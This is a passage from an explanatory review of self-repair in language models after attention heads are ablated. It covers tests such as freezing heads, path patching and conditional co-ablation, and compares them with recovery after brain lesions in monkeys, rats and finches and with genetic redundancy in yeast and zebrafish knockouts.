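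The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. Across 12 tests on four kinds of heads in GPT-2 small, the method's ranking agreed with directly measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed the main induction heads together with ten heads chosen by each method. Averaged over model families, the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation caused 6.7 times as much damage as random heads. A gradient-based method that used only the intact network did slightly better, at 6.9 times as much.

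### Freezing the parts that respond

Finding heads that matter after an ablation doesn't prove that they changed their behaviour. To test this, a researcher removes the primary set S and freezes a suspected group R at its outputs from the intact run. The repair that R carries is

Y(S removed) − Y(S removed, R frozen).

With the name movers removed, freezing the eight heads ranked highest by conditional co-ablation causes a drop of 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups. Freezing random heads causes an average drop of 0.27, but the results vary widely.

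However, a large loss from freezing heads doesn't show that they are backups. The gradient-based method's top eight heads include none of the documented backups, yet freezing them produces a loss of 1.36. Freezing blocks every kind of response, including that of a copy-suppression head that would otherwise stop opposing the answer. It also creates a conflict inside the network, because the frozen heads still output what they did when S was present.

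Researchers can freeze the final normalisation, or every normalisation step, by reusing the scale from the intact run. When Gong and colleagues froze the scale throughout GPT-2 small, conditional co-ablation's score rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The backup heads kept about 81% of their growth, while the other heads' average growth became negative. Rescaling had therefore made the backup heads harder to detect rather than creating them.

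Freezing *all* later components leaves only a head's direct effect on the output. This reveals a name mover even when the network would otherwise compensate for its loss, but it misses any head that works by supplying information to other heads.

### Patching one path at a time

Path patching changes what one component sends to another and leaves the first component's other connections unchanged. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes it as patching connections rather than components. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to separate two cases that look the same in an ordinary ablation. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B also receives A's output and strengthens or cancels its signal.

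For example, ablating A might lower the score by 0.8 in both cases:

| Path from A | A works through B | B partly cancels A |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the output | 0 | −2.0 |
| Through B | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| Total | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Only the second network contains self-repair, and testing the two paths separately reveals it.

A path test can miss a backup that responds indirectly, as the backup heads in the Pythia models seem to do.

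### Patching and ablation can disagree without any repair

If a component changes the answer when patched but not when ablated, that suggests self-repair but does not establish it. Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that the two results can differ even in a network where no component responds to any other.

In the theorem, each component i adds β_i α_i(x) to a score on input x, and the sign of the total decides the answer. A researcher can patch a component from input A into input B, or ablate it by deleting its term.

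- **Patching** changes the score by β_i(α_i(A) − α_i(B)), the difference between the two inputs.
- **Ablation** changes it by −β_i α_i(B), the component's level on the current input.

Neither quantity limits the other. For example, if three components each add 1 to the score on input A and −0.5 on input B, and a constant adds 0.5 on both, the score is 3.5 on A and −1 on B.

| Intervention on input B | Score | Answer |
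|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | B |
| Patch one component | +0.5 | A |
| Ablate one component | −0.5 | B |
| Ablate all three | +0.5 | A |

Patching any one component changes the answer, but ablating any one does not. Conversely, if a component adds 2 on both inputs, ablating it removes that 2, but patching it changes nothing.

Comparing scores instead of answers distinguishes this network from one with self-repair. Each single ablation raises the score by 0.5, and ablating all three raises it by 1.5, so the interaction is zero. A backup would produce a non-zero interaction.

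Khemais found a similar disagreement in a small transformer trained to recall pairs of symbols. Patching the output of the first MLP layer moved the score slightly past its value on the other input, with a median recovery of 104%, and changed the answer in 85% of cases. But when Khemais removed the corresponding directions from that layer's weights, the model still answered 57% of the affected inputs correctly.

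The theorem is exact only if components don't influence each other, and in a real transformer they do. Across 39 ablations in five small trained networks, its predictions tended to be less accurate when the measured interactions were larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83. A cut-off that had separated good from bad predictions in the first 14 ablations failed on the full set.

### An order of tests

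*Causal Interventions*, a set of online notes, recommends comparing ablation with activation patching and path patching, and ablating the target together with any component suspected of compensating for it. The tests below are ordered from least to most work.

Suppose a researcher ablates head H in a model with 144 heads, and the logit difference falls only from 3.50 to 3.45. The researcher has saved the activations from the intact and ablated runs. The results in this example are invented. One pass means one run over the whole set of prompts.

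| Test | New passes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Calculate H's direct contribution from the intact run | 0 | 1.20 |
| 2. Repeat the ablation with another replacement value, then with the normalisation frozen | 2 | Losses of 0.06 and 0.10 |
| 3. Run the corrupted prompts, then restore H in them | 2 | Gain of 1.10 |
| 4. Compare later heads' direct contributions with and without H | 0 | Three heads contribute 0.95 more |
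| 5. Remove those three heads, alone and together with H | 2 | Losses of 0.30 and 1.25 |
| 6. Remove H and freeze the three heads | 1 | Loss of 0.95 |
| 7. Repeat tests 5 and 6 with 20 random sets of three heads | 60 | Interactions near zero |
| 8. Patch the path from H to each of the three heads | 4 | Two respond directly |
| 9. Run conditional co-ablation with H as the primary set | 286 | One more backup |

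The gap between H's direct contribution of 1.20 and the loss of 0.05 shows that something compensates. Even if the direct contribution had been close to zero, H could still have been supplying information to other heads, and the restoration in test 3 might have revealed this.

In test 5, the interaction is 1.25 − 0.05 − 0.30 = 0.90. The interaction can also be positive if the three heads only stop opposing the answer when H is removed, so the researcher should check what they do once H is gone. Removing them then causes a further drop of 1.20, which means that they now support the answer. If they had only stopped opposing it, removing them would have caused almost no further drop.

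Test 4 finds only heads that write directly towards the answer, so the scan in test 9 is still useful even though it takes much more compute. The scan needs two passes for each of the other 143 heads, or one if the researcher has already ablated every head separately. The whole sequence takes at most 357 passes, compared with 10,296 for testing every pair of heads. On a single GPU with 48 prompts, Gong and colleagues' scan took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads.

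If all of these tests find nothing, H probably does little on these prompts. If only the scan finds nothing, H may belong to a group of three heads that can each do the job alone. Removing H and one of the others still leaves the third to do it, so no head's effect grows. Restoring H on the corrupted prompts would still reveal its role, because all three heads are corrupted there. The researcher can then add a suspected partner to the primary set and repeat the scan. This takes 142 new passes, because the earlier measurements can be reused.

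## How does this compare with compensation after brain lesions?

An animal can lose part of its brain and still perform a task that this part normally supports, much as a network can lose an attention head and still give the right answer. The processes are quite different, because a network responds to an ablation within one forward pass, using the same weights, while a brain adjusts over hours, days or months, and the animal may also relearn the task.

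An ablation is therefore more like the sudden inactivation of a brain area, before the brain has had time to adjust. In several well-studied cases, animals perform much worse just after an inactivation than some days after a permanent lesion of the same area.

### Was the area ever needed?

Suppose a surgeon removes a brain area, the animal fails at a task, and a week later it performs normally. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2023) gives two explanations. Either the task never directly involved the area, or another area compensated for its loss.

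If the area was never involved, the early failure needs another explanation. It could come from the surgery itself or from *diaschisis*, a temporary dysfunction in brain areas far from the damage, which can occur when those areas suddenly lose their usual input.

If another area compensated for a lesion, it may have been able to do the job all along, or it may have learned to do it afterward. In biology, *degeneracy* means that different structures can do the same job. Redundancy, in the strict sense, means that there are several copies of the same structure. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are in between, since they are the same kind of component as the name movers but only four of the eight behave much like them.

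A small ablation effect in a network has the same two explanations, but a network doesn't go through a period of failure and recovery that could help a researcher choose between them.

### Two routes to an eye movement

Researchers have studied this problem in detail in saccades, the quick jumps that the eyes make from one target to another. The frontal eye field, in the cortex, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, both help produce saccades. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) explains that both structures connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes, and that electrically stimulating either one triggers a saccade.

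*Effects of frontal eye field and superior colliculus ablations on eye movements* (Schiller, True and Conway, 1979) reported that disrupting either pathway caused only subtle deficits, whereas disrupting both abolished the control of saccades. In a test described in MIT's *The Neural Control of Visually Guided Eye Movements*, monkeys picked pieces of apple out of slots in a board. Monkeys that had lost both structures on both sides of the brain made almost no eye movements towards the pieces but still removed and ate them, so counting only the pieces eaten would not have revealed the deficit.

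The intact brain does not work like the OR gate from joint ablation, in which either of two components is enough, although these results look similar. Suddenly silencing one structure does a great deal of harm. *Dynamic control of eye-head gaze shifts by a spiking neural network model* cites an experiment with muscimol, a drug that suppresses neurons for a few hours. After large injections into the superior colliculus on both sides, a monkey could no longer make any saccades to visual targets. After a permanent lesion, accurate gaze shifts return, though they are slower and start later.

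In another experiment, reviewed by Bell and Bultitude, researchers silenced the superior colliculus with a local anaesthetic and then electrically stimulated the frontal eye field. The stimulation produced a saccade in only about half of the cases, and where the eyes landed varied unusually widely, though it should have worked as usual if the two routes were independent. Bell and Bultitude take this to mean that one structure can compensate for the permanent loss of the other, but only after the brain has reorganised.

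On this interpretation, the brain works like an OR gate only after recovery. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the logit difference persists in the same run in which the name movers are missing. However, silencing the superior colliculus may also have disturbed the brainstem circuits that both routes share, in which case the eye-movement experiment would exaggerate how much the frontal eye field depends on the superior colliculus.

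The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus also affect each other. In *Frontal Eye Field Inactivation Reduces Saccade Preparation in the Superior Colliculus*, Dash, Peel and colleagues (2018) cooled the frontal eye field in monkeys and found less preparatory activity in the superior colliculus. Any change in the monkeys' saccades is therefore a total effect, combining the loss of the frontal eye field's own signal to the brainstem with a change in the signal from the superior colliculus.

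How complete a recovery looks also depends on the test. Earlier studies had found that monkeys recovered quickly from the loss of the frontal eye fields. Schiller and Chou (1998), in *The effects of frontal eye field and dorsomedial frontal cortex lesions*, used harder tasks, with two or more targets that appeared at slightly different times, and found large, long-lasting deficits. Similarly, a network that seems to compensate fully for a missing head on IOI sentences may not do so on other text.

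In people, temporary disruption and permanent damage to the same brain area can even have opposite effects. Bell and Bultitude report that patients with permanent lesions of the frontal eye fields are worse at suppressing unwanted eye movements. Temporarily disrupting this area with magnetic pulses through the skull made healthy people better at it.

### When silencing one area disables another

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, investigated why temporary inactivation can do more harm than a permanent lesion. They chose learned skills that animals don't practise day to day, to rule out relearning as the cause of any recovery.

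Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for a drink of water. Rats keep this skill after a lesion of the motor cortex. But when the researchers injected muscimol into a much smaller part of the motor cortex in five trained rats, performance dropped sharply and the paw movements became disorganised. They later destroyed the motor cortex in one of these rats, and ten days afterwards the rat performed as well as before the lesion. In five other rats, stimulating the motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill.

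Zebra finches showed the same mismatch, and the researchers could also record what happened downstream. The brain area Nif sends excitatory input to HVC, which is essential for song and probably controls its timing. Birds with a permanent lesion of Nif sang normally when they started singing again two days after surgery. Birds with muscimol in Nif usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the unstructured sounds of young birds, or of adults without a working HVC. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so leakage into HVC probably didn't cause the disruption.

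Otchy and colleagues then destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC on the same side. They analysed the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif there:

- **Immediately:** HVC's background activity fell dramatically.
- **Within hours:** This activity recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours, meaning that about 63% of the loss was made up in that time. The birds started singing again after 1.3 hours on average, and some of their first songs were badly degraded.
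- **By the second day:** The songs were reliably back to normal.
- **By the third day:** HVC's activity during song differed from its original pattern by no more than the usual drift in such recordings.

The electric current used to destroy Nif might have disturbed HVC directly. But HVC's activity changed more in birds that had lost more of Nif, which suggests the missing input was the main cause.

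To explain the recovery, Otchy and colleagues simulated HVC as a chain of neuron groups, each triggering the next, with extra excitation from Nif. An example with invented numbers shows how one neuron in the chain could fail and recover.

| Stage | Input from the chain | Input from Nif | Firing threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact brain | 8 | 4 | 10 | Fires, since 12 exceeds 10 |
| Just after losing Nif | 8 | 0 | 10 | Silent, since 8 is below 10 |
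| After adjusting | 8 | 0 | 7 | Fires, since 8 exceeds 7 |

The chain stores the order of the song throughout, so the bird has nothing to relearn. Each neuron only has to return to its usual level of activity, a process called homeostatic regulation. In the simulation, losing Nif made the song slower and more likely to stop early. Both changes occurred in the real birds and then disappeared. Otchy and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could also explain the recovery.

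They call an area *permissive* if a behaviour needs the area's activity while it happens but gets no essential information from it. An *instructive* area supplies information or computation that the behaviour can't get elsewhere. By this definition, Nif is permissive for singing a song the bird has already learned. It is also important when young birds learn a song by imitation, so its role depends on the task.

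This is the closest biological match to an off-distribution state. HVC fails because its input is abnormally low, even though the missing input carried nothing essential to the song. Zero ablation can disrupt a transformer in the same way by removing a component's constant background. In both cases, judging by the immediate loss would overestimate how much information the missing part contributed. An optimal ablation of Nif would replace its input to HVC with the steady excitation that best kept HVC working.

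The match is limited because a network's thresholds are fixed. An ablated network would stay in the second row of the table no matter how many times a researcher ran it.

Disturbing Nif's input doesn't always disrupt song. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025) found that 200-millisecond pulses of light on Nif's connections in HVC changed HVC's activity in anaesthetised birds but left the song of four singing birds unchanged. The pulses were much briefer than an injection of muscimol, which may be why HVC could tolerate them. Otchy and colleagues didn't record from downstream areas in the rats, so their explanation for the lost skill is less certain there.

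### Recovery without practice

Other finch experiments support the idea that song can recover without relearning. Poole, Markowitz and Gardner (2012), in *The Song Must Go On*, cut HVC in two on both sides of the brain. The birds' songs became slower and more variable but recovered within days.

Poole and colleagues then tested whether the birds needed to hear themselves or practise to recover. Deafened birds recovered the normal duration of their songs, though not quite the original sound. Birds prevented from singing for four days sang almost normally on the fifth, with syllables only about 2% longer than before. Most of the recovery therefore required neither hearing nor practice. But the initial damage to the song was small, and recovery from more serious damage may depend more on hearing.

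A bird can also recover its song while parts of its brain remain abnormal. Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023, *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*) permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC with a virus. It made these neurons produce part of the tetanus toxin, which stops them from signalling to other neurons. Unlike a lesion, this left the neurons alive and the rest of HVC in place.

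The songs began to degrade after two to five days and were unrecognisable by day 10. By about day 70 they were very similar to the originals. At night, however, HVC neurons still fired less than those of control birds, while neurons in RA, the motor area that HVC drives, fired more. Some other measures returned to normal, including the rate of unusually large voltage swings in HVC.

These comparisons use recordings from birds at rest in the dark, because the damaged songs varied too much for the researchers to line up recordings made during singing. They therefore can't establish whether HVC's activity *during* song returned to its original pattern. They do show that a bird can sing normally again without its brain returning to normal, just as a network can recover its logit difference without recovering the lost information.

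Torok and colleagues also tested whether the recovery depended on LMAN, an area that young birds need for learning to sing. They destroyed LMAN in three birds before muting the neurons in HVC, and these birds recovered on the same schedule. Adult recovery therefore seems to use a different process from the original learning. At about day 25, HVC contained three times the usual number of microglia, immune cells that help to reshape connections between neurons. This is consistent with some rewiring, though it doesn't prove that microglia caused the recovery.

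### Silencing, waiting and silencing again

Quintana and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish the two explanations of recovery. They trained 13 mice to detect faint visual patterns and used light to silence the primary visual cortex in three stages:

1. They silenced it briefly, on about a third of trials. The mice became much worse at the task on those trials.
2. They silenced it throughout each daily session of about an hour, for six days. By the first full day, performance was close to normal.
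3. They went back to silencing it on about a third of trials. The deficit returned within the first session.

Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally rely on the visual cortex for this task and can use other areas when it is unavailable. If the visual cortex were only permissive, and the mice had recovered in stage 2 because a downstream area had adjusted to the missing input, then brief silencing in stage 3 should not have impaired their performance, but it did.

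In stage 2, the mice's success rate at the start of a session was about the same as at the end of the previous one. If the downstream area had adjusted during each session and then gone back to its old state overnight, when the visual cortex was active, the mice should instead have started each session badly and improved as it went on.

The silencing was incomplete. In separate recordings, continuous light reduced the average firing rate in the visual cortex by 76%, so the remaining activity might have helped the mice recover. However, mice with permanent lesions of the visual cortex also recovered much of their ability within about a week, so at least part of the recovery must come from outside the visual cortex.

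This three-stage test would reveal nothing about an ordinary ablated network. Its weights don't change between runs, so an ablation has the same effect in stage 3 as in stage 1.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The main differences concern what can change after the damage and what a researcher can control.

| | Ablated transformer | Injured brain |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to respond | One forward pass | Hours to months |
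| What changes | Activations only | Activity, sensitivity of neurons, connections and behaviour |
| Where the changes occur | In later layers | In any connected area, including those that supply the damaged one |
| Repeating the same trial | Possible, apart from tiny rounding differences | Impossible, because the animal's state has changed |
| Holding other parts at their intact activity | Possible for any component | Not possible with the same precision |

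In the hydra effect, a later attention layer contributes more after an ablation without having learned anything, so it has no equivalent in slow recovery from a brain lesion. The nearest equivalent would be a second brain pathway that took over within the same movement. In the eye-movement and birdsong experiments, the animals failed at first and compensated later. When part of a neural network is removed, the rest often limits the damage immediately but does no better on later runs.

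Causes are also easier to trace in a transformer because its computation runs only from earlier layers to later ones. When the model generates text, an ablation can affect earlier layers only by changing a token that the model then takes as input. In the finch, HVC is part of a loop through the thalamus, so damage anywhere in the loop can affect the rest of it.

Because a network can be rerun exactly, a researcher can also remove the name movers while holding the backup heads at the outputs they had in the intact network. The equivalent experiment on eye movements would require cooling the frontal eye field while making every neuron in the superior colliculus fire exactly as it would have without the cooling, which no current method can do.

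Researchers can also damage a neural network much more precisely than a brain. Bell and Bultitude describe how imprecise surgery on monkeys led researchers to conclude, wrongly, that either the amygdala or the hippocampus could largely support memory for objects without the other. Removing either structure had caused mild deficits in recognising objects, and removing both had caused severe ones, but the surgery had also damaged the nearby rhinal cortex. When later researchers used a toxin to destroy both structures while sparing that cortex and the nerve fibres passing through the area, the monkeys had no deficit. Damage to the rhinal cortex alone caused deficits like those in the original experiment.

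Replacing one attention head's output does no such accidental damage, because the contributions of all other heads in the same layer stay in the residual stream. Later components may still respond badly to the replacement, but the researcher can record every change. Patching the whole residual stream is more like cutting a bundle of nerve fibres, because it replaces everything that earlier layers wrote there.

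### Training a network after damaging it

Recovery in a brain is more like what happens when a researcher keeps training a network with a component missing. The weights can then change, so the remaining components can adjust to unfamiliar inputs or take over the missing component's function. Engineers do something similar when they permanently remove parts of a network (pruning) and then train it further to recover the lost accuracy.

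Further training could also help distinguish adjustment from relearning. A researcher could train only the biases, which act like the firing thresholds in the HVC example, in one copy of the damaged network, and train all the weights in another. If the first copy recovered fully, the remaining components probably needed only to readjust to the missing input. If only the second recovered, they probably had to learn something new. Neither result would be conclusive, because changing the biases alone can also alter what a network computes.

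The researcher could then put the missing component back and ablate it again, as in the third stage of the mouse experiment. If performance fell as much as it did after the first ablation, the retrained network would still rely on the component whenever it was present. If performance barely fell, the network would no longer depend on it.

Even so, such an experiment would mainly show what the network can learn to do without the component. To find out what the component originally did, a researcher would still need to study the original weights, because further training might create a backup that wasn't there before.

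## How does this compare with redundancy in gene knockouts?

Biologists who disable a gene often see no change in the organism, just as researchers who ablate an attention head may see almost no change in the output. In both cases, the missing part may not be needed for what was tested, or something else may compensate for its loss. Geneticists have studied this problem on a much larger scale than anyone has in neural networks. They have found that some ways of disabling a gene trigger compensation that others don't.

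A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually encodes a protein. The cell copies the gene into messenger RNA (mRNA) and translates the mRNA into the protein. To knock out a gene, researchers delete it or mutate it so that the cell can't make a working version of the protein.

### Most yeast genes seem dispensable

In 2002, a consortium of laboratories released a collection of baker's yeast strains that each lack one gene. In *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome*, Giaever, Chu and colleagues report deleting 5,916 genes, about 96% of those they attempted. Only 1,105 genes (18.7%) were essential, meaning yeast could not grow without them in a rich medium containing glucose. About 15% of the surviving strains grew slowly, so roughly 70% of deletions had no obvious effect on growth. That figure depends on how small an effect counts, and *Power provides protection* puts the share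 with no detectable effect at about two-fifths.

Rich medium is an easy test because it supplies much of what a cell would otherwise have to make. For example, strains that can't make the amino acid tryptophan grow in rich medium but not in medium with too little tryptophan. In 2008, researchers reported 1,144 tests of the deletion strains under different chemical and environmental stresses, in which 97% of the deletions measurably affected growth.

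Turco, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome*, later pooled 14,495 published screens of the yeast knockout collection. They counted an effect as strong if a strain was more than three standard deviations from the most typical strain in that screen. Virtually every knockout had a strong effect in at least one screen, but the median knockout had one in only 0.6% of screens.

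The claim about every gene is weaker than it sounds. If the measurements were just normally distributed noise, a strain would pass the threshold in about 0.27% of screens, or about 39 of 14,495. A single strong result is therefore poor evidence that a gene matters. The median of 0.6% suggests that most genes matter under few of the tested conditions.

Testing an ablation only on IOI sentences is like testing a yeast gene knockout in only one growth medium. If a head matters on only 0.6% of prompts, ablating it may have no visible effect on a narrow task, even if no other head can replace it. A researcher would have to try other tasks to find the head's role, since removing more heads on the same task wouldn't reveal it.

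### Duplicate genes and alternative pathways

A gene can also be dispensable because the genome contains a similar copy. Giaever and colleagues found such a copy for 8.5% of the non-essential genes and 1% of the essential ones. By these figures, about 420 of the deleted genes have a copy. Roughly 3% of the genes with a copy are essential, compared with 20% of those without one.

This difference doesn't prove that the copies compensate, because genes with copies may have been less important from the start. *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis* avoids this problem by adding the copies artificially. The researchers gave cells one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein and then introduced random mutations. Fluorescence disappeared in 73.7% of the variants with one copy and 59% of those with two. If each copy failed independently with a probability of 0.74, both would fail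 with a probability of 0.74² ≈ 0.55, close to the observed 59%.

But duplicate genes can't explain most of the dispensable genes in yeast. One estimate, based on the effects of combining deletions, attributes about 25% of yeast's tolerance of deletions to duplicates. Their contribution in mice is disputed. *Effect of Duplicate Genes on Mouse Genetic Robustness* describes two studies in which genes with duplicates were essential about as often as genes without them.

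Another explanation is that unrelated genes provide a second way to do the same job. In yeast, the gene ARO1 helps make a group of amino acids that includes tryptophan, while BAP2 and TAT1 encode transporters that import amino acids of this group. *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* reports that deleting ARO1 together with either transporter gene does much more damage than the separate deletions would predict. A cell that can't make these amino acids can still import them if the medium contains them. A researcher can therefore reveal the role of ARO1 by deleting a transporter gene or removing these amino acids from the medium.

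### Backups that respond to the loss

A cell may survive a gene deletion without changing because an alternative pathway was already running. In other cases the cell responds to the loss, as a network does in self-repair.

Hickman and Rusche describe one such response, the closest genetic match to a backup head, in *Substitution as a Mechanism for Genetic Robustness*. The yeast protein Hst1p normally works with a group of proteins, the Sum1 complex, to keep certain genes switched off. Deleting the gene for Hst1p switches these genes on much less than deleting the gene for Sum1 does, partly because a related protein, Sir2p, takes Hst1p's place in the complex. *The role of duplications in the evolution of genomes highlights the need* notes that Sir2p helps to keep these genes off only when Hst1p is absent.

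A protein can also suppress its own substitute. In mice, Rpl22 binds to and destabilizes the mRNA of a related gene, Rpl22l1. According to *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss*, this is one way losing a gene can increase the amount of a related protein. Similarly, the name movers in GPT-2 small seem to inhibit their backup heads.

Evolution probably preserved most of these substitutes for their own roles, not simply as spares. *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast* explains that two fully interchangeable copies rarely last, because mutations can destroy one without harming the cell. Copies that survive have usually taken on different roles, though some can still replace each other. Sir2p, for example, has other functions when Hst1p is present.

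### Deleting two genes

Geneticists look for hidden redundancy by deleting genes in pairs. Let W be a strain's fitness, here its growth rate divided by that of unmodified yeast. If two deletions act independently, geneticists expect the double mutant's fitness to be the product of the two single-mutant fitnesses. The genetic interaction is the difference between the observed and expected values:

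ε = W_ab − W_a·W_b.

If deleting gene a leaves a fitness of 0.9 and deleting gene b leaves 0.8, the expected fitness with both deleted is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

| Observed W_ab | ε | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0 | No interaction |
| 0.40 | −0.32 | Negative interaction: the double mutant grows more slowly than expected |
| 0 | −0.72 | Synthetic lethality: yeast survives either deletion but not both |
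| 0.80 | +0.08 | Positive interaction: the double mutant grows faster than expected |

A positive interaction can occur when both genes encode parts of one protein complex. Once the first deletion has broken the complex, the second does little further damage.

The product rule is partly an empirical choice. *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* compared it with two alternatives on a large set of yeast double mutants. When the fitter single mutant had a fitness of about 0.72, the product rule had a median error of 0.8%. Adding the two fitness losses gave predictions that were 9.8% too low, and using the lower single-mutant fitness gave predictions that were 16.8% too high.

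They also showed why a product might arise. In one simple model, a cell makes precursors with efficiency κₙ, assembles them into proteins with efficiency κₜ, and divides its resources between the two steps so that it grows as fast as possible. Its growth rate is then proportional to

1/(1/κₙ + 1/κₜ).

If both efficiencies start at 1, halving one reduces fitness to 2/3, and halving both reduces it to 1/2. The product rule predicts 4/9 ≈ 0.44 for halving both, which is fairly close to the actual 1/2, while adding the losses gives 1/3.

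### The yeast interaction map

In 2016, Costanzo and colleagues mapped genetic interactions in yeast using more than 23 million double mutants, covering about 90% of its genes. They found roughly 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. The average gene had about 100 negative interactions, or 2% of the genes tested with it, so most pairs of deletions combined roughly as the product rule predicts.

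The researchers couldn't delete essential genes, so they used mutations that only partly disabled them at the test temperature. These genes had about five times as many interactions as the non-essential ones. But a negative interaction between two essential genes often doesn't indicate redundancy. Of the pairs that belong to the same essential protein complex, 63% interacted negatively, probably because a cell can tolerate one weak part in a vital complex but not two. Similarly, if a researcher weakens two heads in a network without fully removing them, a large joint effect could mean that both belong to one fragile computation, even if neither could replace the other.

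Deleting genes in pairs can also miss redundancy among larger groups. One family of yeast transporters has many members with overlapping functions, and Costanzo and colleagues found relatively few interactions for these genes. Deleting two transporters has little effect if a third can do the same job, and the same is true of ablating two of three interchangeable heads.

### Comparing the two formulas

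The interaction used for neural networks is the joint loss minus the sum of the separate losses. This corresponds to ε on a logarithmic scale, where products become sums. Logit differences are already on that scale, because each is the logarithm of the odds of the correct token against the wrong one.

Jointly ablating name movers and backup heads in GPT-2 small illustrates this if we divide the odds by the odds in the intact network and treat the result like fitness.

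| Heads removed | Loss in logit difference | Remaining share of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Backup heads | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Both, expected without interaction | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Both, observed | 1.30 | 0.27 |

The network formula gives an interaction of +0.72, while the genetic formula gives ε = 0.27 − 0.56 = −0.29. The signs differ because the network formula measures how much is lost, while the genetic formula measures how much remains. Redundancy therefore appears as a positive interaction in network ablations and a negative one in gene knockouts.

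The sizes differ because ε predicts fitness by multiplication but measures the error by subtraction. Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, call the formula "chimeric" for this reason. They prefer the ratio W_ab/(W_a·W_b), whose logarithm is the network interaction with its sign reversed. For example, ε is −0.10 for a strain with a fitness of 0.71 when 0.81 was expected, and also for one with a fitness of 0.06 when 0.16 was expected. The ratio shows that the first strain has lost 12% of its expected fitness and the second 62%.

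The two genetic formulas always agree on the sign of an interaction between two genes, but they can disagree for three. Suppose every single mutant has a fitness of 0.8, every double mutant 0.5 and the triple mutant 0.2. After allowing for the pairwise interactions, the chimeric formula predicts 0.176 for the triple mutant, so the three-way interaction is positive. The ratio formula predicts 0.244, so the interaction is negative. When Chitra and colleagues recalculated 7,957 published three-gene interactions in yeast, 12% changed sign. Probabilities and logit differences could likewise lead to opposite conclusions about interactions among three or more heads, so researchers should choose the scale before measuring them.

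### When the mutation triggers the compensation

Researchers can also knock a gene down, which leaves the DNA intact but reduces the amount of protein the cell makes from it. In zebrafish, they often use morpholinos, short synthetic molecules that bind to an mRNA and can block its translation.

Rossi and colleagues (2015) found that the two approaches gave different results for *egfl7*, a gene active in developing blood vessels. Embryos with a morpholino against *egfl7* had severely malformed vessels, but *egfl7* mutants had no obvious defects (*Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model*). This was surprising because a mutation should remove at least as much of the protein as a morpholino does.

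The morpholino might also damage something other than its target, and *Genotype to Phenotype* notes that researchers had largely blamed such off-target effects for differences between knockdowns and mutants. Rossi and colleagues tested this by injecting the morpholino into *egfl7* mutants. An off-target effect should harm mutants as much as normal fish, but the mutants were less sensitive. The Emilins, genes with related functions, were also more active in the mutants but not in the knockdown embryos. This is good evidence that the mutants compensate for the loss of *egfl7*, but it doesn't rule out off-target effects in other morpholino experiments.

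In 2019, two groups traced this kind of compensation, called transcriptional adaptation, to the faulty mRNA that a mutant gene produces. Many mutations put an early stop signal in the mRNA, and the cell detects and destroys these copies. This destruction can increase the activity of genes with similar sequences, some of which can do the missing gene's job. The response therefore depends on how researchers disable the gene.

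| Method | What happens to the gene's mRNA | Transcriptional adaptation? |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation with an early stop signal | The cell makes faulty mRNA and destroys it | Often |
| Deletion of the whole gene | The cell makes none | Little or none |
| Morpholino that blocks translation | The mRNA remains, but the cell can't translate it | None in the *egfl7* experiment |
| CRISPR interference, which blocks copying of the gene | The cell makes much less | None expected |

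*Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* (El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that a missing protein isn't the trigger. In mouse cells, a mutation that makes the mRNA of the gene *Actg1* unstable increases the activity of a related gene, *Actg2*. The increase persisted when the researchers gave the mutant cells a working copy of *Actg1*. Adding a short RNA that matched 75 letters of *Actg1* also raised *Actg2* activity, even in normal cells.

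### How the response works and how common it is

Researchers still disagree about how the faulty mRNA activates other genes. *Exon-dependent transcriptional adaptation by exon-junction complex proteins Y14/RNP-4 and MAGOH/MAG-1* describes two models. In Ma and colleagues' model, the mRNA interacts with COMPASS, a group of proteins that makes related genes more active by chemically marking DNA's packaging. In the other model, fragments of the destroyed mRNA travel to the nucleus and activate genes with matching sequences.

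The 2026 experiments support a role for fragments but also suggest that the two models overlap. El-Brolosy and colleagues disabled genes across the mouse genome to find which ones the response requires, and identified ILF3, an RNA-binding protein that moves between the nucleus and the rest of the cell. They also found that parts of COMPASS affect the response and that ILF3 binds to one of them. The roundworm *C. elegans* has no direct equivalent of ILF3, so it must use a somewhat different route. *Transcriptional adaptation in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that the worm's response requires proteins that process small RNAs.

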